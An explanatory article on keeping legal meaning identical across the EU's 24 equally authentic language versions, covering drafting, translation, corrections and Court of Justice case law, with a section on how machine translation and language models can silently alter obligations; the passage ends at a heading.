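# Keeping the same meaning across languages when AI drafts or translates binding texts: lessons from EU law

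## What does it mean for a law to be authentic in 24 languages?

When the European Union adopts a regulation, it publishes the text in 24 official languages. Each version has the same legal force, and none outranks the others as the original. Lawyers call this equal authenticity. A court in Lisbon applies the Portuguese text in its own right, just as a court in Dublin applies the English one.

In practice, drafters write the first text in one language, today mostly English, and translators produce the rest, so the versions sometimes differ. A difference that would change the legal result is a divergence. Courts then have to find one meaning for all 24 texts, and a person who obeyed a faulty version may turn out to have broken the law. AI systems can now draft and translate such texts. Whether they can keep an obligation the same across languages depends on what "the same" means in law, which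 European institutions have been working out since 1958.

### The legal basis

The rule is explicit for the founding Treaties. Article 55 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) lists the 24 languages and declares the texts in all of them "equally authentic". The list began with ten languages, as the older wording in EUR-Lex's *Treaty on European Union (consolidated version)* (2006) shows, and grew as countries joined. Member states may also translate the Treaty into other languages that have official status on their territory, such as Catalan in Spain. The Council keeps certified copies of these translations in its archives, but they do not become authentic texts.

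For ordinary legislation, the legal basis for authenticity is thinner than one might expect. The Council set the language rules in its first regulation, now available in updated form as EUR-Lex's *Regulation No 1* (1958). Article 4 requires the institutions to draft regulations and other documents of general application in the official languages, and Article 5 requires the Official Journal, the Union's law gazette, to be published in all of them. The word "authentic" appears in none of the regulation's articles, only in EUR-Lex's standing notice above the text. The notice warns that consolidated versions, which have all amendments merged in, have no legal effect and that the authentic texts are those in the Official Journal.

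The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, filled this gap in 1982 in *CILFIT*, an Italian case about when national supreme courts must refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. It observed that the language versions of Community legislation "are all equally authentic". Van der Jeught (2025) points out in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* that this was an obiter dictum, a remark that the judges did not need in order to decide the case. The Court had not mentioned equal authenticity when it first dealt with a divergence between language versions, some fifteen years earlier. Accession treaties also give the principle some support, since they make existing EU acts authentic in a new member's language on the same terms as in the older languages. The Court repeated the rule in 2021, in *Consorzio*, and it is now settled law.

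### Official, working and authentic

An official language is one in which the Union has duties to the public. Under Regulation No 1, citizens may write to the institutions in any of the 24 official languages and must receive a reply in the same language. A working language is one that staff use among themselves. Article 1 makes the same 24 languages both official and working, but Article 6 lets each institution choose its languages for specific cases, and in practice the institutions work in far fewer. The judges of the Court of Justice usually deliberate in French. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multilingualism Policy* explains that they need a common language because their deliberations are secret and interpreters cannot attend.

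A text is authentic if courts may treat its wording as the law or ruling itself. An authentic text can be a translation. Judges at the Court of Justice draft in French, and translators then put the judgment into the language of the case. That translation is the authentic version and takes priority if the two disagree. In *Multilingualism and Multijuralism*, Schilling (2011) reports a similar practice for some Commission decisions, based on an account by William Robinson, who has written on how the Commission drafts. According to Robinson, decisions addressed to a single recipient went through every internal stage in English, and translators put them into the recipient's language only at the end. Only the translation was authentic, and Robinson added that the Commission too often had to correct translation mistakes in it when the English needed no correction.

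Irish gained these statuses one at a time. It has been a Treaty language, with an authentic text of the Treaties, since Ireland joined in 1973. It became an official language only in 2007, and until the end of 2021 the institutions did not have to translate all legislation into Irish because there were too few translators.

### Equal texts, or one that prevails

States that conclude treaties often choose not to make every language version equally authentic. Schilling calls the EU's arrangement "strong" multilingualism and contrasts it with a "weak" kind, in which one text is authentic and the others are official translations of it. The International Law Commission, the group of jurists who drafted the modern law of treaties, collected examples of both in its 1966 commentary. Japan and Ethiopia concluded a treaty of friendship in 1957 in Japanese, Amharic and French, and agreed that the French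 text would prevail if the others diverged. The peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War has authentic texts in French, English and Russian. Its Italian text is only "official", which is a weaker status in treaty law than in EU law and means that the states signed the text without accepting it as authoritative.

The main attraction of a prevailing text is that it gives a court a final answer when language versions differ, but it doesn't remove the need to compare them. The Commission asked whether judges should turn to the prevailing text at the slightest difference in wording, or only after trying to reconcile the versions by normal means. Tribunals had done both, and the Commission left the question to the intention of the parties.

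Having several equally authentic texts can help readers interpret a law, because one version may be clear where another is obscure. Schilling calls using several languages to fix a law's meaning "linguistic triangulation", but doubts that anyone can do it with 23 of them, the number at the time. Schilling concludes that strong multilingualism cannot make up for the problems it causes. In practice, according to the guide to the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37*, courts comparing formally equal treaty texts often give priority to the clearer one, or to the one in the language they know best.

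### Article 33 of the Vienna Convention

Article 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out a procedure for treaty texts that diverge, starting with the status of each text. Every text that the parties authenticated, or formally fixed as definitive, has equal authority unless they agreed that a particular one prevails. A version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty says so or the parties agree.

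The terms are also presumed to have the same meaning in each authentic text. Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati (2018), in *Comparative Interpretation of Multilingual Law in International Courts*, derive from this presumption a right to rely on a single text until doubt arises. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted interpreters to examine every language version before deciding on a meaning, but the Commission rejected this as too demanding.

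If a comparison reveals a difference, the interpreter applies the ordinary rules of Articles 31 and 32. Article 31 calls for a good-faith reading that gives the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 adds the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. These rules are often enough, because one text has several possible senses and one of them matches the other text. In the *Elettronica Sicula* case, the International Court of Justice reconciled the English word "interests" with the Italian *diritti reali*, a narrower term for rights in property, by reading the English in the narrower sense. In a dispute over Canadian timber, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization chose the broad sense of "goods", because the English word can be narrow or broad while the French *biens* and the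 Spanish *bienes* are broad.

No general rule favours the narrower reading. The Permanent Court of International Justice seemed to set such a rule in the *Mavrommatis* case of 1924, when it chose the more limited interpretation that fitted both texts. The commentary printed by the United Nations treats that choice as right for that case only. The International Law Commission also declined to create a presumption in favour of the clearer text, or of the language the negotiators drafted in, because too much depends on the circumstances.

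If the difference survives all of this, the interpreter adopts, as a last resort, "the meaning which best reconciles the texts", having regard to the treaty's object and purpose. (The Commission's draft had asked for a meaning that reconciled them "as far as possible", without mentioning purpose here.) The *LaGrand* case of 2001 is close to a pure example. Under the English text of its Statute, the International Court of Justice may indicate provisional measures that the parties "ought" to take, while the French text has *doivent*, "must". The United States had executed a German national in spite of such an order. The judges reasoned that the Statute's purpose was to let the Court settle disputes, and held that these orders are binding. Anyone who had read only the English could fairly have thought otherwise. The word "best" in Article 33 allows for this, since the reconciled meaning need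 not be the natural reading of every text.

These rules do not govern EU legislation directly. Only states can be parties to the Convention, though the Court of Justice has held that the customary rules it reflects also bind the EU institutions. The Court has developed its own method for interpreting EU laws, which gives more weight to a law's purpose and calls for comparing the language versions even when the meaning is not in doubt.

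### Same effect, different words

The International Law Commission insisted that "in law there is only one treaty", with one set of terms and one common intention, even when two authentic texts seem to conflict. The same idea applies to an EU regulation. Two versions have the same meaning if, for any set of facts, the same people must, may or must not do the same things under the same conditions.

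Legal texts in different languages can use matching words and still differ in meaning. Africa's regional refugee convention protects people who flee events that seriously disturb "public order", and the French and Arabic texts use what look like exact equivalents. Yet the English term centres on peace and security, while the French extends further towards individual rights and the Arabic also covers public morality, so the choice of language affects who counts as a refugee. Conversely, words that look different, such as "peace" in English and *tranquillité* in French, can mean the same thing in the right context. The Court warned in *CILFIT* that even when all versions agree, EU law has its own terminology, and its concepts need not mean what they mean in national law. Germany and Austria share a language but not a legal system, and van der Jeught concludes that meanings can differ even where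 the translation looks perfect. For this reason, Martina Bajčić, a legal scholar at the University of Rijeka, finds it unsurprising that the Court gives literal interpretation less weight than other high courts do.

The effect that matters is the one the legislature intended, but that intent is hard to establish. A parliament has no single intention, since its members read different language versions and may vote for the same clause hoping for different results. The language of the negotiations does not settle the question either. Negotiators may well have worked out a treaty between Mexico and Slovakia in English, but the Mexican senators who approved it had a Spanish text in front of them. The intent that courts cite is partly their own reconstruction, based on the wording, the aim of the rules and whatever record survives.

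Sometimes the parties never agreed on a meaning that could be reconstructed later. The commentary in the United Nations volume lists incomplete agreement between the parties among the causes of discrepancies, and Schilling (2010), in *Beyond Multilingualism*, blames "the ruses of politicians" as well as the fallibility of translators. Van der Jeught observes that EU legislators often need some ambiguity to reach a compromise, and that the Commission's guidelines tell translators to ask, when in doubt, whether an ambiguity is intended. A faithful translation has to be about as vague as the source, and in the same places. Suppose ministers cannot agree whether firms should report an accident within a day or within a week, and settle on "promptly". A translator who writes the equivalent of "immediately" makes the sentence clearer but changes the law.

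### How software produces a translation

A dedicated translation system is a neural network that engineers train on millions of sentence pairs, each a source sentence with its human translation. EU legislation has supplied a good many of them. The software cuts the source sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. One part of the network, the encoder, adjusts these numbers to fit the context, so that "bank" next to "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" next to "loan". Another part, the decoder, builds the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the words it has already produced. For a source *x* and a translation *y* of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of these steps:

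P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

Translation software is trained to assign higher probability to human translations, and when it translates, it searches for an output with high probability. Many such systems translate each sentence separately, so they may translate a term defined in Article 2 differently in Article 30.

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on a more general task. It learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text in many languages, most of it not in translated pairs, and is then trained further to follow instructions. To get a translation, the user supplies the source text and a request, and the model continues that text token by token. Since the model can take in a long document at once, the user can add the whole act, a glossary or earlier legislation and ask for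 consistent terms. This flexibility also lets the model paraphrase, or tidy up a passage that the legislators left untidy, and it may word the same sentence differently on a second run.

Neither procedure includes a step that checks whether the obligation has survived. Both favour probable wording, which depends largely on which words usually follow each other in the target language. "The operator may notify the authority" is as good a sentence as "the operator shall notify the authority", but only the second imposes a duty. A reviewer can therefore learn very little from smooth grammar about whether the meaning has been kept. Van der Jeught expects AI to help catch obvious mistranslations while a law is still being made, but fears more hidden discrepancies between versions that seem to agree at first sight, and expects human review of such texts to take longer than planners assume. This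 is a lawyer's argument rather than a test result, though it fits the way the systems work.

A single AI system can now produce all 24 versions of a law faster than people can compare even a few of the 276 possible pairs. A misreading that one translator would once have made in one language can now enter many versions at once.

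## How are the language versions of an EU law made and corrected?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took four years to pass and has since been corrected three times. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the first text in 2012. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amended it, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 4 May 2016. Most major EU laws are made this way.

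Somssich (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*, writes that in practice all but one of the 24 language versions are translations, and so calls the theory that they are produced in parallel a fiction. According to Stefaniak, in *Terminology management and terminology quality assurance*, English replaced French as the main drafting language many years ago and is now used to draft the vast majority of EU legislation.

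The European Commission's translators produced almost 2.5 million pages in 2025, according to its *Key figures for 2025* (2026), and 57% of its translation work serves law-making. The Parliament translated 2.8 million pages in 2022 and the Council 1.3 million. *Translation in the European Union* (Clément-Wilz, de Laforcade and Cennamo, 2025) reports that around 4,300 translators work in the EU institutions, along with some 600 lawyer-linguists, lawyers whose job is to make sure that a law's language versions have the same legal effect.

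### The English draft

Specialists in a Commission department write the proposal, usually in a language that is not their own. Native speakers then check the English, but there isn't always time for a proper edit. In 2018 the Commission's editors worked on 51% of its major initiatives, down from 62% the year before, and the European Commission's *2018 Annual Activity Report* (2019) explains that departments under time pressure often did not take up the offer of editing.

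A mistake in the draft spreads to every language version because translators reproduce it faithfully. In all language versions, a 2017 Commission regulation on feed additives repealed the wrong acts and left in force some it should have repealed. The error disturbed the market before the Commission corrected it in 2018, according to *Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union* (Baryń and Kowalski, 2024).

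Ambiguity causes a different problem, since translators may resolve it differently. English has fewer grammatical markers, such as gender, than French, and some scholars argue that this leaves more room for divergence. In the phrase "the certificate for the machine, which must bear the owner's name", the English drafter may not have noticed that "which" could refer to either the certificate or the machine. A French translator who writes *lequel* puts the name on the certificate, while one who writes *laquelle* puts it on the machine.

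The Parliament, the Council and the Commission have issued a *Joint Practical Guide* for drafters. According to Stefaniak, it says that drafters should define their terms, keep the whole act logically consistent, and never use one term for two concepts. They should also use the same term for the same concept throughout. If a drafter writes "operator" in one article and "company" in another, 23 translators have to guess whether the two mean the same thing. Stefaniak adds that EU drafters prefer neutral terms to those borrowed from a national legal system, because borrowed terms carry their national meaning and are harder to translate.

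### Translation, and the reuse of old translations

The Commission's translators make the first real choice of words in the other languages. National legislators consult experts who know the local vocabulary for, say, chemicals or processed food, but Somssich points out that such experts have little or no part in EU law-making. The translators therefore often have to find the right term without much help. Outside contractors did 36% of the Commission's translation in 2025, and in-house staff check their work.

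An error at this stage usually stays in one language, which makes it harder to notice. A 2014 regulation on state aid made an exception for small firms that had existed for "less than" three years. The Romanian version said "at least" three years, reversing the exception. The Commission corrected the error more than six years later, according to *The Duty to Compare Language Versions of EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2026). The Romanian sentence was clear, so nothing in it would have made a reader suspicious.

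Translators usually build on earlier translations. When the Commission's translation service accepts a request, its software sends the source document to Euramis, a shared database of earlier translations. Euramis finds identical or similar passages and returns their existing translations, which the translator can keep, adapt or reject. The software then uploads the finished translation to Euramis for reuse. The database now holds 100 billion tokens in 24 languages (Ellinides, 2026, *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI*). For single terms, translators can consult a second database, IATE, where translators and terminologists from all the institutions have collected more than 6.5 million entries.

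This reuse helps because EU laws constantly quote and amend one another. If a 2026 regulation amends one from 2014, its terms should match the older text in every language, or readers may think the new wording has a new meaning. EU translators therefore have to use the institutions' term databases and earlier translated legislation, and the terms they find there are binding if the context is the same.

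The same rule also preserves mistakes. A translator who spots a poor term in the older law can repeat it, or use a better one and create an inconsistency that a court might take for a deliberate change. In 2020 the Commission had to correct the Danish, French or Slovak versions of three related acts on motor vehicles. Among other things, translators had used a single word for two very different fuel terms. The Commission corrected the acts together because some of the errors in one automatically affected the wording of the others. The case shows how a bad term can spread through connected laws, though Baryń and Kowalski do not trace these errors to Euramis.

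Somssich expects machine translation to make this worse. Developers train the Commission's system, eTranslation, on the contents of Euramis, so it will tend to propose whichever term came first, even a provisional one from a policy paper. A Commission paper of 2012 called geo-blocking *geografische Sperre* in German, but the German text of the regulation that the Commission proposed on the subject in 2016 used *Geoblocking*. Somssich thinks that a system trained on the earlier paper might have kept the old term, and that a translator checking its output might have accepted it. This outcome is hypothetical, but Somssich cites studies in which translators often overlooked terminology errors when editing machine output.

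### Amendment and final checking

The proposal then goes to the Council and the Parliament, which can change it a great deal. In the Council, national officials discuss it in working groups before ambassadors and ministers take over. In the Parliament, committees propose amendments. Translation follows each round in each institution. The Council's translators start from the Commission's version but may alter it, and a government that dislikes a term in its own language can ask for another or enter a formal reservation about the wording. Governments can also influence many of the detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself, because committees of national representatives review them. Stefaniak notes that it is not uncommon for a national administration to replace a term that EU translators had chosen with care.

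Amending a law piecemeal can also introduce errors. In 2010 the legislators updated the EU's staff rules and ordered that "Union" replace "Communities" and "Community" throughout. One article had given the rights in an official's writings to the Community "to whose activities" the writings related. After the replacement, the article read as if there were several Unions, and it no longer covered people working for Euratom, the separate atomic energy community. The instruction was correct for most of the text, but the legislators had to rewrite this sentence in 2013.

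Before adoption, lawyer-linguists compare the language versions and bring them into line without reopening the political agreement. Their work matters most in the Council and the Parliament, because the Commission's legal and linguistic check generally covers only the acts it adopts itself, not its proposals. The translations of a proposal can therefore go through years of negotiation before a lawyer properly compares them. By then, everyone involved may be used to a poor term.

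Even publication can add a mistake. In June 2023 a Council regulation on sanctions against Iran appeared in the Official Journal with three dots where its number should have been. A correction in all languages followed three days later.

### Traffic in both directions

The English text can change while it is being translated. Translators have to decide what a sentence means before putting it into another language, so they are often the first to see that it could mean two things. Somssich explains that if another version reveals an error or an ambiguity, the institutions may change the English text. This is limited in practice because all the translations are in progress at the same time, so a translator can seldom consult a finished version in a third language.

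After several rounds of drafting, it may be hard to say which text is the original. Van der Jeught gives the example of a law first written in French and later amended in English, and calls this the "vanishing original", a phrase from the translation scholar Cay Dollerup.

A language version can also depart from the source on purpose. Most languages translated the GDPR's English term "personal data breach" word for word, as did the Hungarian version of the Commission's 2012 proposal. But the Council's 2016 Hungarian text used *adatvédelmi incidens*, "data protection incident", and no other language version of the GDPR uses the word "incident" here. Somssich traces the phrase to a 2012 agreement with the United States on airline passenger data, where it translated the American term "privacy incident". Hungary put the phrase into its own data protection law in 2015, while the GDPR was still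 under negotiation, and Somssich presumes that Hungarian experts in the Council's working groups then asked for it to be used in the GDPR.

The GDPR defines a "personal data breach" as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The Hungarian version uses an unusual term for this, but that should not change anyone's duties as long as its definition matches the others. The term fits Hungarian law but hides the link to the other language versions. Somssich suspects that a literal translation, which a machine would probably have produced, might have been better.

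Translators sometimes depart from the English because the text's author tells them to. In early 2020, the Commission's first documents about Covid-19 said "outbreak" in English, but its translators were told to write the equivalent of "pandemic". Anyone comparing the versions without knowing this would have mistaken 23 correct translations for errors.

### Corrigendum or correcting act

An error found after publication can be corrected in two main ways. One is a corrigendum, a notice in the Official Journal that quotes the faulty passage after the word "for" and gives the right one after the word "read". It has no number, preamble or signature, and the Treaties do not list it among the EU's legal acts. Lawyers treat it as information on how to read the original act, and it takes its legal force from that act. If there are too many mistakes to list, the institutions may republish the whole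 text as a corrigendum. They did this on a large scale after ten countries joined in 2004. The institutions had rushed out laws just before the deadline and then had to reprint 2,897 pages of the Official Journal in all the official languages.

A correcting act is a new law that amends the old one. It goes through a full adoption procedure, and its preamble explains the error and identifies the language versions that contain it. The act usually appears in all 24 languages even if only one version was faulty, and the versions in the other languages state only that the correction does not concern them.

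The Commission requires a correcting act for errors of substance. Its translation service may correct a translation by corrigendum only if the error is in the translation and not the original, is evident in itself or from a comparison with the original, and does not affect the substance. The Commission's Legal Service must confirm which kind of error it is. The Parliament and the Council, however, use corrigenda for nearly all corrections. Baryń and Kowalski found only one law, a 2005 directive, in which the two institutions openly corrected an earlier law.

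The GDPR shows how much a corrigendum can change. The first corrigendum, in November 2016, mostly fixed references and grammar in four languages. The second came out in all languages on 23 May 2018, two days before the regulation began to apply, with 15 corrections in English and nearly 80 in Slovenian. One correction concerned which organisations must appoint a data protection officer. In several versions, including the English, one condition had been large-scale processing of sensitive data "and" data on criminal convictions, and the corrigendum replaced "and" with "or". Read literally, only the corrected condition covers a private clinic with thousands of health records and no criminal ones. The third corrigendum, in 2021, made one change in Polish and 181 in Finnish.

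The Commission is also inconsistent in choosing between corrigenda and correcting acts. In 2023 it used a corrigendum to move a deadline for reports by member states from November to December, which changed their obligations. In 2020 it adopted a full correcting act to insert a missing product code for ethyl alcohol, although it considered that the omission raised no concerns. The form of a correction therefore doesn't reliably show how important it is. A correction of either kind can apply from the date of the original act, so it may affect people who have already acted on the faulty text.

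The choice of form still matters, because a corrigendum gets less scrutiny than a new law. In the Council, lawyer-linguists prepare the corrigendum and send it to their colleagues in the Parliament. They also send it to the national delegations, unless the mistake arose after signature. For a mistake in the Danish version of a regulation on statistics, the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) gave member states eight days to comment. Under the Parliament's rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2023), the responsible committee examines the draft. The correction then passes without a vote unless a political group or a minimum number of members asks for one within 24 hours. This speed helps people who rely on the text, but the procedure suits a misspelt name better than a changed condition. Baryń and Kowalski recommend that the Parliament and the Council use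 correcting acts for errors of substance.

### How common are corrections?

Baryń and Kowalski searched EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, for both kinds of correction.

| Year | Correcting acts | Corrigenda in English | Corrigenda in French | Corrigenda in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 74 | 101 | 125 |
| 2014 | 19 | 112 | 175 | 161 |
| 2018 | 27 | 103 | 119 | 139 |
| 2022 | 73 | 137 | 174 | 166 |

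The Commission adopted all 73 correcting acts of 2022. The rise since 2018 may be due to more errors, better detection or a stricter choice of form. Baryń and Kowalski are optimistic and see many corrections as a sign that the system finds its mistakes. Drawing on Prieto Ramos (2020), in *Facing Translation Errors at International Organizations*, they agree that the number is acceptable given the volume of translation. But a count of corrections leaves out the mistakes that nobody has found, and the Romanian case suggests that these can be old and serious.

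The Commission has found very few errors in its own translations. It measures this by dividing the number of translations it formally corrected in a year by the number from that year and the previous two years that could have needed correction. The rate was 0.42% in 2015 and 0.17% in 2018, both below the tolerated maximum of 0.5%.

A 2023 study by Palotai-Torszas and Palotai gives a much higher figure. Van der Jeught cites it because there are no general statistics. The study covered consolidated versions, which merge a law with its later changes. Corrections accounted for 40% of these versions for directives (laws that member states must turn into national law), 36% for regulations and 24% for decisions. Between 94% and 97% of the corrections concerned one or more particular languages.

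These percentages count consolidated versions rather than laws, so they do not mean that 40% of directives contain an error. A law that nobody has amended or corrected normally has no consolidated version and is not counted, while a law with many changes has several. The figures also include both misprints and errors of substance. Some corrections may not fix an error at all, since member states often ask for a corrigendum to replace an EU term with the one in their national law. Stefaniak cites Biel and Pytel's *Corrigenda of EU Legislative Acts as an Indicator of Quality Assurance Failures* (2021) on this practice.

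Part of the gap between the two sets of figures arises because the Commission counts single translations, and each law has 23 of them. If each translation independently had a 0.5% chance of containing an error that needs correcting, the chance that a law had at least one faulty translation would be 1 − 0.995²³, or about 11%.

Many lawyers blame multilingualism for the number of corrections, and the share that concerns particular languages seems to support them. Ellen Heinemann of the University of Cologne doubts this explanation in a 2026 working paper that van der Jeught cites, and the table gives her some support. Drafts are usually written in English, so if translation caused most errors, English should need far fewer corrigenda than the other languages. Yet it had 137 in 2022, against 166 in Polish. Most of the English ones probably corrected the draft itself and so applied to every language,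 which would leave only about 30 specific to Polish. Thirty in each of 23 languages would still add up to several hundred, enough to make up most of the EU-wide total. Both sides may therefore be right, since most corrections concern a single translation, but most of those that a Polish reader comes across go back to mistakes in the original draft.

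## How does the Court of Justice decide when the versions differ?

The EU institutions do not find every divergence before someone relies on the text. If the outcome of a lawsuit depends on one, the national court can ask the Court of Justice what the provision means. The answer, called a preliminary ruling, settles the meaning for all 24 languages.

The Court restated its method in October 2025 in *On Air Media*, the case that followed from the Romanian mix-up of "at least" and "less than" three years. Van der Jeught quotes the passage in *Comparative Law and Language*. In case of doubt, courts must interpret a language version in the light of the others, not in isolation. All versions have, in principle, the same weight. If they diverge, courts must look to the purpose and general scheme of the rules, but their interpretation must not deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. The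 Court developed this method case by case from the late 1960s, and how it works is easier to see in the older cases than in the formula.

### No version on its own

In 1969 the Commission allowed member states to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on welfare who presented a coupon. The German and Dutch texts required a coupon issued in the person's name (*auf ihren Namen ausgestellten Gutschein*, *op naam gestelde bon*). The French and Italian texts required only an individualised coupon (*bon individualisé*, *buono individualizzato*), so a serial number could be enough. Germany issued cards with the holder's name and address. Erich Stauder, who received a benefit for people disabled in the war, objected to showing shopkeepers his name, and a court in Stuttgart asked the Court of Justice whether the condition was lawful.

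In *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm, Sozialamt* (1969), the European Court of Justice could not have followed a majority, because there were two language versions on each side. The judges reasoned that a decision addressed to all member states must apply uniformly, so nobody can interpret one version in isolation. They looked for the drafters' real intention and aim in the light of all four texts, and reasoned that the drafters could not have meant to be stricter in some countries than in others. They added that "in a case like the present one" the most liberal reading should prevail if it is enough to achieve the aim.

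The drafting history supported the same reading. A committee had removed a reference to the buyer's identity from the draft, and the Commission explained that it had then overlooked the German and Dutch versions. It corrected both while the case was pending. The Court held that the coupon had to identify the beneficiary, though not necessarily by name. The ruling did not forbid names, so Germany could keep using its cards.

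The Court has wavered on whether a reader may rely on a version that seems clear without checking the others. In *van der Vecht* (1967), its first case on a divergence, it called for comparison only in case of doubt. Thirty years later, in *Ferriere Nord*, a company relied on the Italian text of a competition rule and argued that other versions matter only if one's own is unclear. The Court rejected this argument. *On Air Media* uses the words "in case of doubt" again, but they are hard to apply because the comparison itself often raises the doubt.

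The Court does not give a language version less weight because it is a translation. *Multilingual Law and Judicial Interpretation in the EU* (Ćapeta, 2009) gives the example of *Profisa* (2007), which concerned the Lithuanian text of a 1992 directive on alcohol duty. Lithuania joined the EU in 2004, so its text had to be a translation. The Court departed from the Lithuanian wording only because the directive's purpose required a different meaning.

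### Comparing the words

A judge must decide what each version means before comparing them. In *EMU Tabac* (1998), a British buyer had ordered cigarettes from Luxembourg through an agent, hoping to pay the lower Luxembourg duty. A directive allowed this for goods that people bought for their own use and transported themselves. The buyer's side argued that seven versions, including the English and the French, did not rule out using an agent. The Danish and Greek versions clearly required the buyer to transport the goods in person. The Court replied that the versions contradicted each other only if one accepted the buyer's reading of the other seven.

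Dictionaries do not remove this difficulty. One adviser to the Court consulted them and concluded that the English "details" and the German *Angaben* were broader than the Spanish *señas* and the French *coordonnées*. Ćapeta replies that consulting a dictionary is itself a choice, and that another reader might have found no difference.

In other cases the versions plainly differ. One example is *Kerry Milk v Minister for Agriculture and Fisheries* (1977), better known as *North Kerry Milk*, a case about the processing of skimmed milk that the Irish High Court referred to the European Court of Justice. The English text depended on when a sum became "due and payable". The other versions used words for a right or an obligation, without mentioning payment. A person can owe money before having to pay it, so the English wording could point to a later date than the others.

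The Court looked for a solution that favoured none of the texts. It admitted that resolving differences between the versions may "run counter to the concern for legal certainty", because a court may have to depart from a text's natural meaning. Ćapeta thinks the Court drew the wrong conclusion from this. It treated the uncertainty as a reason to prefer no version, but did not address the position of a reader who had relied on one.

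### Purpose and general scheme

The Court's standard approach to differing language versions comes from a deportation case later the same year. Pierre Bouchereau, a French mechanic working in London, had twice pleaded guilty to possessing drugs, and a magistrate was considering whether to recommend deporting him. Under a directive on free movement, previous convictions could not by themselves justify "measures" against a worker from another member state. The British government argued that a court's recommendation was not a "measure", because the minister did not have to follow it.

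At the hearing, the government also relied on other articles of the directive. Warner (1977), in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Warner*, found that these articles gave little help. An Advocate General gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide. In the Dutch, English, French and German texts, Articles 8 and 9 did not use the word "measure", and Article 10 used it in a different sense. The Italian text used *provvedimenti* in Articles 3, 8 and 9 but *misure* in Article 10, and the Danish text used a different term in each of those four articles.

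In *Régina v Pierre Bouchereau* (1977), the European Court of Justice held that the terminology could not settle the question and that, where versions diverge, courts must interpret a provision "by reference to the purpose and general scheme of the rules". Because the directive protected workers' freedom to live in another member state, a court's recommendation counted as a measure if the minister needed it before ordering deportation. Warner had pointed out that the opposite result would be odd, because a court could then have recommended deportation for old convictions alone, although the minister could not have ordered it on that ground.

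Purpose means what the rules are for, and general scheme means how the provision fits with the other rules. The formula is still in use; Advocate General Spielmann cited *Bouchereau* for it in December 2025.

The Court often relies more on a law's purpose than on a comparison of its language versions. In a case decided in 2018, a German producer had sued a competitor for selling a drink containing milk as "egg liqueur". The English, French and Spanish definitions contained a closed list of ingredients. The German one covered a drink "which contains" egg yolk, egg white and sugar or honey, and so left room for others, while the Italian called these ingredients *elementi caratteristici* ("characteristic elements"). The Court read the definition narrowly, to protect consumers, fair competition and the reputation of spirit drinks. Bajčić (2020), in *Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making*,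 finds the Court's discussion of these aims more helpful for understanding the decision than its comparison of the versions.

### The limit set by clear wording

The last step is meant to stop judges from using purpose to rewrite a law. Szabados's *The Role of Language in Legal Interpretation* describes a 2005 dispute over organic food. Spain reserved *ecológico* and *eco* for organic products but let other producers use *biológico* and *bio*. The Commission argued that a common market could not protect "bio" in some countries and not in others. The Court relied mainly on the text of the regulation and ruled for Spain. The Commission had not shown that Spanish shoppers generally took *bio* to mean organic. In a 1996 tax case, the Court also refused to go beyond the wording, because doing so would have taken a tax advantage away from companies.

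The limit is harder to apply when only one version is clear but wrong. In *On Air Media* the Court called the faulty Romanian text "clear and unambiguous", yet held that the rule had meant the opposite from the start. It reasoned that otherwise two clear but incompatible rules would have coexisted for years. The limit therefore seems to protect wording that the versions share, not wording in a single version that departs from the others.

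### What national courts have to do

National courts mostly apply EU law without asking the Court of Justice how to interpret it. But a court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer a question of interpretation if it needs the answer to decide the case. Some supreme courts avoided referring questions by declaring a provision so clear that it needed no interpretation, a doctrine called *acte clair*.

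In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice accepted the doctrine but made it difficult to use. Before a supreme court treats a point as clear, it must bear in mind that the language versions are equally authentic, so interpreting them "involves a comparison". It must also allow for the EU's own legal terminology and read the provision in context, in light of the aims of EU law and its state of development at the time.

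Taken literally, the first of these demands required an Italian judge to compare seven language versions in 1982, and would require comparing 24 today. Few people thought the Court meant it literally. Paluszek, in *The Equal Authenticity of Official Language Versions of European Legislation*, quotes Advocate General Jacobs, who called this a disproportionate effort for national courts and noted that the Court of Justice itself rarely did it. In Ćapeta's reading of *CILFIT*, the Court listed the difficulties of interpreting EU law to persuade the supreme courts to refer more questions without coming into open conflict with them.

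*Consorzio Italian Management* (2021) relaxed the requirement. In paragraph 43, the Court repeated that one version cannot be the sole basis for interpreting a provision or override the others. But in paragraph 44 it added that a court of last instance does not have to examine every version, only to take into account the divergences "of which it is aware", in particular those that the parties have pointed out and that have been verified.

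A supreme court thus no longer has to search for divergences, but it may not ignore one it knows about. This partly addresses a concern of Bajčić, who had warned a year earlier that a state might have to pay damages because its courts had failed to compare versions. It also leaves more of the work of comparing versions to the litigants, who were already doing much of it. In the judgments Ćapeta studied, the parties often started the comparison, looking for a version that suited them better. The national courts that raised language questions came from only four countries: Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Lithuania. The sample was small, but it suggests that many divergences go unnoticed because nobody in the courtroom looks for them. Van der Jeught adds that even after *Consorzio* there is no clear test of when a court should have had doubts.

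### Is there a majority rule?

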